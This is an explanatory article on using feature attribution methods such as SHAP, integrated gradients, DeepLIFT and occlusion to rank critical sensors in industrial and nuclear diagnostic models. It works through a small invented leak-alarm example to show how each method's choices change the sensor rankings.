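# Using feature attributions to rank critical sensors and set their valid ranges in diagnostic models

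## Diagnostic models, their sensor inputs and the two questions asked of them

A diagnostic model is a learned model that maps the sensor readings of a machine or plant to a fault class, an anomaly score or an estimate of remaining useful life (the operating time left before failure). Researchers have built such models for jet engines, water treatment plants and nuclear reactors, often as neural networks whose calculations nobody can follow by inspection. Feature attribution methods explain a model's output by assigning each input a number for how much it contributed to that output. Engineers use these attributions to decide which sensors are critical to a diagnosis, and some have also tried to use them to find the range of readings over which the diagnosis holds.

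Chae, Kim and Koo (2024) pursued both aims together in a pilot study from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System*. Since 2022 KAERI has been developing a support system for reactor operators, with a module that diagnoses the state of the plant. The researchers wanted to find the data this module depends on most, because those data would need the most protection. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the inputs. They applied it to three accidents: a loss of coolant, a steam generator tube rupture, and an excess steam demand, in which too much steam leaves the steam generators.

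The result was one surface plot per accident, with time on one axis, the plant variables on another and relevance as the height. The surface for the loss of coolant is fairly even, with a few local peaks. Relevance varies more sharply in the tube rupture, where some variables matter only at particular moments, and one tall peak stands out in the excess steam demand. Chae and colleagues conclude that such methods helped to identify "critical variables and their domains".

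It is hard to say what "domains" means here. None of the plots' three axes shows sensor readings, so the plots can link relevance to a group of variables and a stretch of time, but not to the range of pressures or temperatures over which a diagnosis holds. The study gives no numerical limits either. Even the tall peak is ambiguous, since the text describes it as a critical variable or a critical time point. The plots are pilot results and should be judged as such, but finding the limits within which a variable matters requires evidence that a relevance plot does not contain.

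### Classifiers, anomaly detectors and life estimators

A fault classifier assigns readings to one of a fixed list of conditions. Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, trained a neural network to do this on a simulator of a generic pressurised-water reactor. The classifier uses 391 parameters from 30 plant systems and components to distinguish 16 conditions: normal operation and 15 abnormal events, including a leaking steam generator tube and a loss of vacuum in the condenser. The simulator recorded every parameter once a second for 60 seconds, and for each second the network receives the current values and their changes over five seconds. Its last layer turns the raw outputs into 16 positive numbers that add up to one, and the largest gives the diagnosis.

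The classifier reached an accuracy of 0.9998 on 315 new scenarios, which came from the same simulator and the same list of events as the training data. This accuracy therefore does not measure how the model would perform on real plant data or on events outside the list. The model would still have to place any such unlisted event in one of its 16 classes.

An anomaly detector needs no list of faults, only a record of normal operation. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, trained theirs on normal data from a six-stage water treatment plant with 51 sensors. The model takes a stretch of past readings and predicts the next reading of every sensor. For each sensor *i* at time *t*, the size of the prediction error then goes through a rescaling, and the largest rescaled error becomes the anomaly score:

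score(*t*) = max over *i* of (error of *i* at *t* − median error of *i*) / interquartile range of the errors of *i*

The median and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the errors) come from the normal training data. Suppose a flow meter has a median error of 0.02 and an interquartile range of 0.01. An error of 0.07 is then 5 interquartile ranges above the median, and the alarm sounds if 5 exceeds the threshold. In a test on days with staged cyberattacks, 97% of the moments the detector flagged were anomalous, and it flagged 72% of all anomalous moments. On a water distribution network with 127 sensors, these figures fell to 76% and 57%.

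How such a detector behaves during a long fault depends on its forecasting model. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose forecasting model on data from the same treatment plant without training it on that plant. The forecast error jumped when an anomaly began and again when it ended. It dropped to nearly zero in between, because the model predicted the anomaly's continuation well once all 100 past readings in its input came from the anomaly. An alarm based on that error would stop before the fault ended.

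The remaining type of model estimates a quantity. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, trained small neural networks to estimate the remaining useful life of jet engines. They used C-MAPSS, a set of simulated engine histories from NASA that most work on the subject uses. The input covers the last 30 operating cycles. The target is the number of cycles left, capped at 125, so engines with 125 or more cycles left count as equally healthy. On the simplest part of the data, their best network was an LSTM (a type designed for sequences), with a root-mean-square error of about 15.5 cycles.

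### Input windows, scores and decisions

Most of these models take in a window, a table with one row per sensor and one column per time step. The jet-engine data have 21 sensor channels, seven of which stay constant when the engine runs under a single operating condition. *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes a model that keeps the other 14 and uses windows of 40 cycles, so each estimate is based on 560 numbers. An attribution method applied to every cell of that window returns 560 attributions, each for one sensor at one time step. Judging whether a sensor is critical therefore requires first combining its 40 attributions into one.

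Some explanation maps can identify important time steps but not important sensors. Nguyen and colleagues also drew maps from attention weights, the internal weights that one type of network uses to emphasise some time steps over others. These maps repeated the same time profile for every sensor.

A model's score is the number it computes, and the decision is the class or alarm that results from applying a threshold to that score. For a life estimate, the threshold may lie outside the model, for instance in a maintenance rule that takes an engine out of service when the estimate drops below 30 cycles. Attribution methods usually explain the score. A sensor can change the score a lot without changing the decision, and a tiny contribution can reverse the decision when the score is close to the threshold.

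### A worked example: the leak alarm

A model small enough to check by hand makes these terms concrete. The leak alarm is an invented diagnostic model with three inputs: pressure *P* in megapascals (MPa), level *L* in per cent and humidity *H* in per cent. Its score is the sum of three parts:

- 0.6 if *P* is below 13 MPa
- 0.1 if *L* is below 40%
- 0.3 if both conditions hold

The model raises the alarm when the score is 0.5 or more. Humidity arrives as an input, but the formula does not use it.

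Contributions are measured against a baseline reading in which *P* is 15.5, *L* is 60 and *H* is 40. Neither condition holds in the baseline, so the score is 0. In the case to be explained, *P* is 12, *L* is 35 and *H* is 70. Both conditions hold, so the score is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.0, which raises the alarm.

| Pressure | Level | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 MPa or more | 40% or more | 0 | no alarm |
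| 13 MPa or more | below 40% | 0.1 | no alarm |
| below 13 MPa | 40% or more | 0.6 | alarm |
| below 13 MPa | below 40% | 1.0 | alarm |

When the pressure is already at 12, a fall in level from 60 to 35 raises the score from 0.6 to 1.0 but does not change the decision. An attribution of the score will still give the level some credit, although the alarm would have sounded without the fall. It is less clear how much credit the level should get, because 0.3 of the increase appears only when both readings are low and cannot be attributed to either sensor alone.

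The answer also depends on the baseline. With the baseline above, the difference to divide among the sensors is 1.0. If the baseline were instead a plant with low pressure and a normal level (*P* 12, *L* 60), the difference would be only 0.4, and all of it would be attributed to the level.

Published studies use different baselines, sometimes without much discussion. Nguyen and colleagues rescaled each jet-engine sensor so that its training average became zero, then used a baseline of zeros for integrated gradients, one of their attribution methods. Since the training engines run until they fail, that baseline is an average of healthy and worn engines and does not represent a healthy one. Shin and colleagues tested their explanations by replacing the most relevant parameters with the simulator's readings for normal operation at the same time step. SHAP, an attribution method derived from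 game theory, commonly measures contributions against the model's average prediction over a dataset, as Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024) explain in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*. Asking why a record differs from normal operation is a separate question from asking why it differs from the average record, and the ranking of sensors can change between them.

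### One case or the whole dataset

A local attribution explains a model's output for one set of readings, while a global attribution describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Global attributions are often computed by averaging the absolute values of many local ones. When the leak alarm receives a record with normal pressure and a level of 35, the score is 0.1 and the level accounts for all of it, so level ranks first locally. Over a dataset with many pressure drops, pressure would rank first globally by a wide margin, and both rankings would describe the model correctly.

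*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) explains an electrical fault classifier with six inputs, both globally and for individual records. The current in phase A ranked first globally, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.13. In individual records it sometimes pushed the output up and sometimes down, which the global figure does not show because it averages absolute values. The paper explains two records individually, one of which the classifier misdiagnosed. SHAP divided that wrong output among the inputs in the same way as it would a correct one.

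### Which sensors, and over which readings

*Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) reported that spacecraft operators still relied mostly on fixed limits for each telemetry channel. When such an alarm sounds, the operator knows which channel caused it, and the permitted range is written down. But fixed limits miss faults whose individual readings all stay inside them. The detector that Hundman and colleagues built for NASA instead predicts a channel's next value and flags large errors. They kept a separate model for every channel, partly so that engineers could trace an alarm to its origin. A model that combines dozens of sensors has neither this traceability nor written limits, so engineers have to work out by analysis which sensors drive the diagnosis and over which readings they can rely on it.

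The need to know which sensors are involved is clearest after an anomaly alarm. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) point out in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* that a detector for industrial control systems does not identify the sensor or actuator that someone has manipulated. The sensor with the largest prediction error may not be the right one. In *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Khosravinia, Gama and Veloso (2026) give the example of a failed valve that disturbs the flow rate and tank level downstream. A detector may mark every affected sensor alike. Maged and colleagues describe an overheating machine tool for which the explanation of the alarm would point to the temperature, while the cause might be a bad thermostat, the coolant or a clogged nozzle.

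"Critical" therefore needs a definition. A sensor may matter because it influences the score, the model's accuracy or the decision, because it is linked to the fault's cause, or because losing it would cause harm. The KAERI group's companion study, *Comparative Analysis of XAI Methods for Critical Parameter Identification and Feature Compression* (Chae, Kim and Koo, 2024), judged sensors by their effect on accuracy. It used seven attribution methods to pick 20 of 116 variables each from a reactor model with 35 fault scenarios, then trained new models on each selection. Even the most frequently chosen variable, a flow reading, appeared in only four of the seven selections.

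Display designs already use such rankings. The display in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) colours each plant system red, orange or yellow according to its contribution to the diagnosis.

Whether the model's output can be relied on is a separate question, as the leak alarm shows. If the pressure transmitter fails and sends 0 MPa, the score is 0.6 and the alarm sounds. An attribution would assign the whole 0.6 to pressure, which correctly describes the formula but is not evidence of a leak. Cho and Lee list similar problems with real reactor models: unpredictable behaviour in scenarios outside the training data, sensitivity to instrument faults, and worse performance where the plant differs from the simulator. The KAERI support system handles some of these problems outside the diagnosis module. A separate network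 checks whether incoming signals resemble its training data, and the system reconstructs signals that fail the check where necessary. Resemblance to the training data is only one of several things engineers mean by a valid range, and the others require different evidence.

For safety assurance, developers must show that a model's errors are acceptable for a stated use under documented operating conditions, and that the plant stays safe when the model is wrong or those conditions no longer apply. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) built such checks into a reactor control system, described in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*. Its diagnosis models had to meet criteria for accuracy and for coverage of the intended scenarios before use. In operation, a large gap between expected and observed plant states triggered an alert and a recommendation to shut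 the reactor down.

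## How attribution methods score a sensor's influence

Every attribution method compares a model's output with the output it would have produced from other readings. The methods differ in which other readings they use and in how they divide a change that several sensors produce together. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method requires such choices and that a study should report them along with its rankings. Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, reviewed 102 articles on explaining maintenance models and found that SHAP, which builds on a formula from game theory, was by far the most common method.

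### Shapley values

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the members of a group. The members join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the proceeds rise on their arrival. That amount depends on who is already there, so the rule takes the average over every possible order of arrival. In a diagnostic model, the sensors take the place of the members, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score when only the sensors in the set *S* are known. With *M* sensors in total, the attribution of sensor *i* is:

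φ(*i*) = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here |*S*| is the number of sensors in *S*. The factor in the first bracket is the share of all sensor orderings in which exactly the sensors in *S* come before *i*.

In the leak alarm, a known sensor takes its reading from the case being explained, and an unknown sensor takes its baseline reading. The score is then 0 with no sensor known, 0.6 with only pressure, 0.1 with only level and 1.0 with both. Humidity never changes it. Adding pressure raises the score from 0 to 0.6 if it comes before level, and from 0.1 to 1.0 if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so pressure receives the average of 0.6 and 0.9, which is 0.75. Level receives the average of 0.1 and 0.4, which is 0.25, and humidity receives 0. The 0.3 that requires both low readings goes to whichever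 of the two sensors comes second, so each gets half of it on average.

Shapley's rule is the only one with four properties:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the score with all sensors known and the score with none.
- Symmetry: two sensors with the same effect in every combination receive the same attribution.
- Dummy: a sensor that never changes the score receives zero.
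- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and derived the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions. The most distinctive is consistency, which requires that a sensor's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the sensor adds at least as much as before to every combination of other sensors. Some older importance measures for decision trees violate consistency.

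The equal split of a joint effect follows from these properties, but people may disagree about whether it is fair. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) asked 34 people recruited online to divide the credit in a similar case, where having both a fever and a cough raised a patient's disease risk by 60 points. An equal split was the most common answer, though some participants gave one symptom more. The result shows that the split seems natural to people without special knowledge. An engineer who knows that the falling pressure caused the falling level might divide the credit differently.

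The same paper also describes SHAP interaction values, which keep joint effects separate instead of dividing them among single scores for each sensor. The values form a table with one entry for each sensor alone and further entries for each pair. For the leak alarm, they are 0.6 for pressure, 0.1 for level and 0.3 for the pair, matching the three terms of the formula.

### What an absent sensor means

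A trained model needs a number for every input, so nobody can simply leave a sensor out. To turn a model into a game, the analyst has to decide what the score is when only some sensors are known. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three definitions of *v*(*S*), known as value functions:

- Fixed baseline: the absent sensors take their readings from one reference record.
- Marginal: the absent sensors take their readings from many background records in turn, whatever the known sensors read, and *v*(*S*) is the average score.
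- Conditional: *v*(*S*) is again an average score, but only over the readings that occur together with the known ones.

The marginal and conditional definitions agree only if the sensors are statistically independent, and sensors on the same plant rarely are. A small background set for the leak alarm shows how much the two definitions can differ. Suppose it holds ten records, eight equal to the baseline (*P* 15.5, *L* 60, *H* 40) and two equal to the leak case (*P* 12, *L* 35, *H* 70). The average score is 0.2, which leaves 0.8 to divide among the sensors.

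The marginal definition pairs a pressure of 12 with the level from each of the ten records, eight of which have a normal level, so knowing only the pressure gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.68. Knowing only the level gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.28. The conditional definition uses only the records with a pressure of 12. These are all leak records, where the level is 35, so the pressure alone gives 1.0. The level alone and a humidity of 70 alone also give 1.0.

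| Absent sensors | Difference to divide | Pressure | Level | Humidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The alarm's formula does not use humidity, but conditional values give it as much credit as pressure because a humidity of 70 reveals that the score will be 1.0. Conditional values correctly show which readings are evidence of a high score, but they mislead an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses, for instance to decide which sensor failures would affect it.

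Marginal values are zero for unused inputs, but they rely on the model's output for combinations of readings that may never occur. None of the ten records, for example, contains the low pressure with a normal level. The leak alarm's formula is just as valid for that combination, whereas a neural network's output may be arbitrary. Conditional values avoid this problem, but the analyst has to estimate how the absent sensors behave given every possible set of known ones, which is difficult with dozens of sensors.

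Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional average, then simplify it for computation. Assuming independent inputs turns it into the marginal average. Also assuming a linear model allows a single calculation, with each absent sensor set to its average reading. These assumptions can change the result. In the ten records, the average pressure of 14.8 and the average level of 55 are both normal, so a record with those average readings scores 0, although the average score is 0.2. Two studies that both report "SHAP values" may therefore have divided different quantities.

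### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and the cost of exact values

The formula runs over every combination of sensors, and each added sensor doubles the number of combinations. The 14 sensors of the jet-engine model described earlier have 16,384 combinations. If each of the 560 cells in its window counts as a separate input, the number of combinations has 169 digits. Exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019, *Explainable AI for Trees*), so no known method computes them efficiently for every model. Analysts can sample the combinations, exploit the structure of a particular type of model, or group inputs to reduce the number of combinations.

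The simplest sampling method draws random orders of arrival and averages a sensor's contribution over them. In the leak alarm, if pressure came before level in seven of ten random orders, its estimate would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 instead of 0.75. More orders reduce the error but require more model runs. For a medical dataset with 333 inputs, the same paper estimates that reasonably precise sampling would take almost two days of processor time.

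KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, replaces the average over orders with a regression. It switches sensors between known and absent, records the score each time, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per sensor. A combination with *s* known sensors receives the weight:

(*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*) ]

C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* sensors out of *M*. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values when the regression uses these weights and includes all combinations. With 14 sensors, a combination with one known sensor gets 924 times the weight of a combination with seven. The weight is infinite when no sensor or every sensor is known, so the fit must match the base value and the actual score exactly. LIME, an earlier method, fits a similar regression with weights chosen by judgement, so its coefficients generally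 lack the Shapley properties. KernelSHAP works with any model because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. With many sensors, it can use only a sample of the combinations, so its results vary from run to run.

TreeSHAP is exact and fast, but it works only for decision trees and sums of trees. A decision tree tests one input at a time to choose a branch. If the tested sensor's value is known, TreeSHAP follows the matching branch. If it is absent, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that took each one. A direct calculation would repeat this for every combination of inputs, so its running time would double with each added input. TreeSHAP instead goes through each tree once, tracking what proportion of the combinations of each size reaches each leaf, and its running time grows with the square of the tree's depth. Lundberg, Erion and Lee report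 that explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs takes 0.08 seconds.

Following the branches in this way only approximates the conditional average, and the approximation depends on how the tree is built. The leak alarm can be written as a tree that tests pressure first or as one that tests level first. Both trees give the same score for every reading. With the ten background records, the calculation gives:

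- 0.76 for pressure and 0.04 for level if the tree tests pressure first
- 0.24 for pressure and 0.56 for level if the tree tests level first

In the pressure-first tree, a known pressure of 12 leads to a branch that only leak records have reached, so the calculation treats the absent level as low too. Pressure therefore gets nearly all the credit. The level-first tree favours level for the same reason. *Explainable AI for Trees* presents the TreeExplainer software, which follows the branches by default but can also treat inputs as independent. With that option, both trees give the marginal values of 0.60 and 0.20. Ensembles combine many trees with different first tests, which probably weakens the effect, but it may remain under the default setting.

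### Gradients and integrated gradients

Neural networks allow an attribution method that takes less computation, because the software that trains them can also compute gradients. The gradient for a sensor is the rate at which the score changes when that sensor's reading changes slightly and the other readings stay the same. It describes the model only near the current readings, so it can completely hide a sensor's influence.

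The leak alarm's score jumps at 13 MPa and at 40%, so these jumps must be smoothed before gradients can be used. If steep ramps replace them, the pressure condition rises from 0 at 13.05 MPa to 1 at 12.95 MPa, and the level condition rises from 0 at 40.1% to 1 at 39.9%. In the case to be explained, the pressure is 12 MPa and the level is 35%, well past both ramps. A small change in either reading leaves the score at 1.0, so the plain gradient is zero for every sensor.

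This problem is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a one-input network, *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though *x* alone accounts for the output being 1 rather than 0.

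Their solution, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along the whole way from a baseline *b* to the actual reading *x*:

IG(*i*) = (*x*(*i*) − *b*(*i*)) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂*f*/∂*x*(*i*), evaluated at *b* + α(*x* − *b*), dα

All sensor readings move together in a straight line from *b* to *x*, and α is the fraction of the distance covered. At each point, the method assigns each sensor the small change in the score caused by its own movement. The attributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*). This property, called completeness, holds only if the score is continuous. The original leak alarm's score has jumps, and its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so integrated gradients would assign zero to every sensor even though the score differs by 1.0.

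With the ramps in place, the calculation works. Pressure falls from 15.5 to 12 and reaches 13 after 71% of the way. Level falls from 60 to 35 and reaches 40 after 80%. Pressure therefore passes its ramp first, while the level is still normal, and receives a score of 0.6. Level passes its ramp when the pressure is already low, so it receives its own 0.1 plus the joint 0.3, for a score of 0.4.

Suppose the baseline level is 41 instead of 60. Both levels are normal, and the alarm's score is the same for both. But starting from 41, the level reaches 40 after only 17% of the way, well before the pressure reaches 13. Level now gets 0.1 and pressure gets 0.9. The result changes at a baseline level of 52.5, where both sensors would reach their thresholds at the same time. The Shapley values stay at 0.75 and 0.25 for any normal baseline level, because their calculation uses only the baseline and actual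 readings.

The methods disagree about how to divide the joint 0.3. Shapley values split it equally, while integrated gradients assign all of it to the sensor that crosses its threshold last. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar conflict for the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) when *x*₁ rises from 0 to 1 and *x*₂ from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to *x*₁, which is the smaller value throughout, while Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. The choice can matter a good deal for a sensor ranking, since the level's share of the leak alarm's score ranges from 10% to 40% for the same model and case.

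Integrated gradients and Shapley values both average over paths from the baseline to the actual readings. Shapley values use every path that changes one sensor at a time, so the model must score records that mix baseline and actual readings, such as a pressure of 12 with a level of 60. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that records unlike anything in the training data could distort the attributions. Integrated gradients follows a straight line, which avoids these mixtures but may still pass through states that the plant never occupies, such as one halfway between two operating modes.

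Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct one, and they recommend checking that it does. The leak alarm needs this check because its ramps are steep. With 25 evenly spaced points, only one lands on each ramp, and the attributions come out as 0.84 for pressure and 2.0 for level. A user who looked only at the ranking would put level first, but one who checked the total could detect the error, because it is 2.84 instead of 1.0.

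Sundararajan and colleagues also advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys no signal, such as a black image for an object-recognition network. Sensor data have no obvious equivalent. Zeros in the original units describe a plant with no pressure and an empty vessel. The leak alarm's score for that record is 1.0, the same as for the actual case, so there is no difference to divide among the sensors and each receives an attribution of zero. Readings from normal operation make more sense as a baseline, but a plant has many normal states, and the result above changed depending on whether the baseline level was 60 or 41.

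Expected gradients average integrated gradients over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data, to avoid relying on a single one. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) states that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baselines. Of the ten background records, eight give 0.6 for pressure and 0.4 for level, and the two leak records give zero for both because they are identical to the case. The averages are 0.48 and 0.32, which add up to 0.8. If half of the baselines had a level of 60 and half a level of 41, all with normal pressure, the averages would be 0.75 and 0.25. These are also the Shapley values, but only because the mixture is even. The attributions depend on which records are in the background set, so a study should describe that set as carefully as it would describe a single baseline.

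### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT also measures contributions against a reference input, but it doesn't need a path from the reference to the actual input. It runs both inputs through the network and records how much each internal unit changes. Working backwards from the output, it divides the change in each unit's output by the change in its input, then multiplies these ratios along the connections that lead back to each sensor. In the saturated example above, with 0 as the reference, the ReLU unit's input falls from 1 to −1 while its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in *x* gives the full difference of 1. DeepLIFT therefore assigns *x* a contribution even in the flat region, where the plain gradient is zero. Its attributions also add up to the difference from the reference output.

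The price is that the result depends on how the network carries out its calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks:

*f* = ReLU( ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂) )

*g* = ReLU( ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂) )

The networks have the same output for every input. Both return 1 at *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1, and both return 0 at the reference, where the inputs are zero. In *f*, the outer unit's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1. The ratio of output change to input change is therefore 0.5, and DeepLIFT assigns 1.5 to *x*₁ and −0.5 to *x*₂. In *g*, the outer unit's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the attributions are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

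An attribution method is implementation invariant if its scores depend only on the relation between a model's inputs and outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP as having this property, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation as lacking it. The two leak-alarm trees show that SHAP can lose the property when software approximates it by following a tree's branches. Without this property, retraining a model could change a plant operator's sensor ranking even if every diagnosis stayed the same.

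Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the model's output among the units of the last layer in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on back to the sensors, keeping the total the same at every layer. Lundberg and Lee describe the method as equivalent to DeepLIFT with a reference in which every unit's activation is zero. The pilot study from KAERI used relevance propagation to map three reactor accidents. If the equivalence holds for the variant used there, its plots show relevance relative to zero activation, not to normal operation. An input of zero could represent the lowest reading in the training data or the average one, depending on how the developers rescaled the data.

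Lundberg and Lee also combined DeepLIFT with Shapley values in Deep SHAP. It computes Shapley values for small components of a network and passes them backwards as DeepLIFT does, with average readings as the reference. This is much faster than KernelSHAP for deep networks, but because it treats the network as a chain of separate components, the result can differ from the Shapley values of the whole network.

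### Occlusion and attention weights

Occlusion is the most direct method. It replaces one sensor's reading with its baseline, keeps the others unchanged and records how far the score drops. In the leak alarm, resetting only the pressure to 15.5 lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.1, a drop of 0.9. Resetting only the level to 60 lowers it to 0.6, a drop of 0.4. Resetting only the humidity doesn't change the score.

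The two drops add up to 1.3, more than the score itself. The joint 0.3 disappears when either reading returns to normal, so occlusion counts it twice. Occlusion undercounts duplicate sensors, since removing one may leave the score unchanged while the other still supplies the same information. Occlusion values are still useful for finding how the score would change if one particular reading returned to normal. But they are not shares of the score, so a chart that shows them as percentages of their total is misleading.

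Attention weights, the source of some of the jet-engine maps described earlier, are usually designed to be positive and add up to one whatever the diagnosis, so their total is the same for a normal window as for one with a fault. They involve no baseline, cannot show that a reading lowered the score, and do not add up to a difference in output. Sundararajan and colleagues also point out that in an LSTM with attention, an input can influence the output through the network's memory, which the attention weights do not cover. A large attention weight therefore does not measure how much a time step contributed, but it is a reason to examine that step with another method.

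### Explaining the score or the decision

All the leak-alarm results so far explain the score. Attributing the decision instead means counting an alarm as 1 and no alarm as 0. Lowering the pressure alone changes the decision from 0 to 1. Lowering the level alone leaves it at 0, and lowering the level after the pressure leaves it at 1. Pressure therefore receives all the credit, whichever sensor is lowered first.

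| Method | Output explained | Pressure | Level | Humidity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fixed baseline | score | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Plain gradient, with ramps | score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline level 60 | score | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline level 41 | score | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Occlusion | score | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.3 |
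| Shapley, fixed baseline | decision | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm sounds exactly when the pressure is below 13 MPa, so the level has no influence on the decision in any other case either. The formula makes this obvious for a model this small, and logical methods can prove that a sensor has no influence in some larger models. An attribution of the score cannot show this, because it gives the level a value between 0.1 and 0.4 without taking the threshold into account.

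Operators can also change the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the alarm would sound only if both readings were low, and the Shapley values for the decision would be 0.5 each, but the attributions of the score would not change. An engineer who wants to know which sensors could cause a false alarm should therefore explain the decision at the threshold in use. Attributing the score is more helpful for learning how the model combines its inputs.

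For a fault classifier, attribution software can explain either the raw score for a class or the probability calculated from the scores of all classes. The probability of one fault rises when the score of another falls, so an explanation of the probability can credit a sensor for one diagnosis only because its reading lowers the score of another.

### Variants for sensor signals

Scoring every time step in a window separately takes a lot of computation and gives results that are hard to read. WindowSHAP, a method for time-series classifiers, cuts each sensor's readings into short stretches and treats each stretch as one input. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for a small research reactor at Purdue University. Their network predicts the reactor's neutron count five seconds ahead from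 the last 30 seconds of eight signals. That makes 240 readings, but only 48 inputs if each stretch lasts five seconds. Grouping the readings reduces the computation but loses detail, because each stretch gets only one score.

Dahm and colleagues also changed the baseline. They held the neutron count and the control rod positions at their values from the first second of the window and set the rates of change and rod movements to zero. A global average did not suit this reactor because it spends most of its operating time at power levels far from its average, and a sudden jump to the average would itself look like an abnormal event. With the new baseline, the attributions show which signals' movements over the last half minute affected the result.

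The attributions explained the size of the network's prediction error, so a positive value means that a signal's movement made the error larger, and a negative value means that it made the error smaller. The tests replaced the neutron count and its companion signals with recorded data from a real shutdown, while the other signals showed the reactor running at steady power. The falsified companion signals received negative attributions because they agreed with the falsified neutron count and helped to predict it. The genuine signals received values near zero. An operator who looked for falsified signals among the largest positive attributions would have missed these companions. A near-zero value is also weak evidence that a signal is genuine, because a control rod that does not move is identical to its baseline and has an attribution of zero by construction.

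Vibration signals need a different adaptation. A damaged bearing produces a small impact each time the damaged spot comes round, and each impact makes the machine ring at a characteristic frequency. Attributions for individual moments mostly mark when the impacts happened, which varies from sample to sample and does not identify the fault. The carrier frequency, at which the machine rings, and the modulation frequency, at which the impacts repeat, are more informative.

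*CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates attributions for combinations of carrier and modulation frequency without retraining the diagnostic model. It transforms the signal into a map with one frequency on each axis. It then places the inverse transformation in front of the model to turn the map back into an ordinary signal, so the combined system can take the map as its input. SHAP can then switch parts of the map on and off as if they were sensors.

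The first test of CS-SHAP used simulated signals in which the cause of every diagnosis was known. Each signal contained one component common to all classes and one specific to its own class. The first fault's component was ringing at 2.5 kHz with 100 impacts per second, and the second's was ringing at 3.5 kHz with 125. CS-SHAP assigned influence to each fault's own component and none to the common one. It also assigned some influence on the diagnosis of one fault to the absence of the other fault's component, which is the effect of competing classes described above.

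On real bearing data, two different faults had components near 3.3 kHz. SHAP values based on the carrier frequency alone assigned both positive and negative contributions to that region, while CS-SHAP separated the faults by their modulation frequencies. The evidence from real machines is weaker than that from the simulation because Chen and colleagues had to identify each fault's characteristic frequencies from the data, so they had no independent record of what the model should use.

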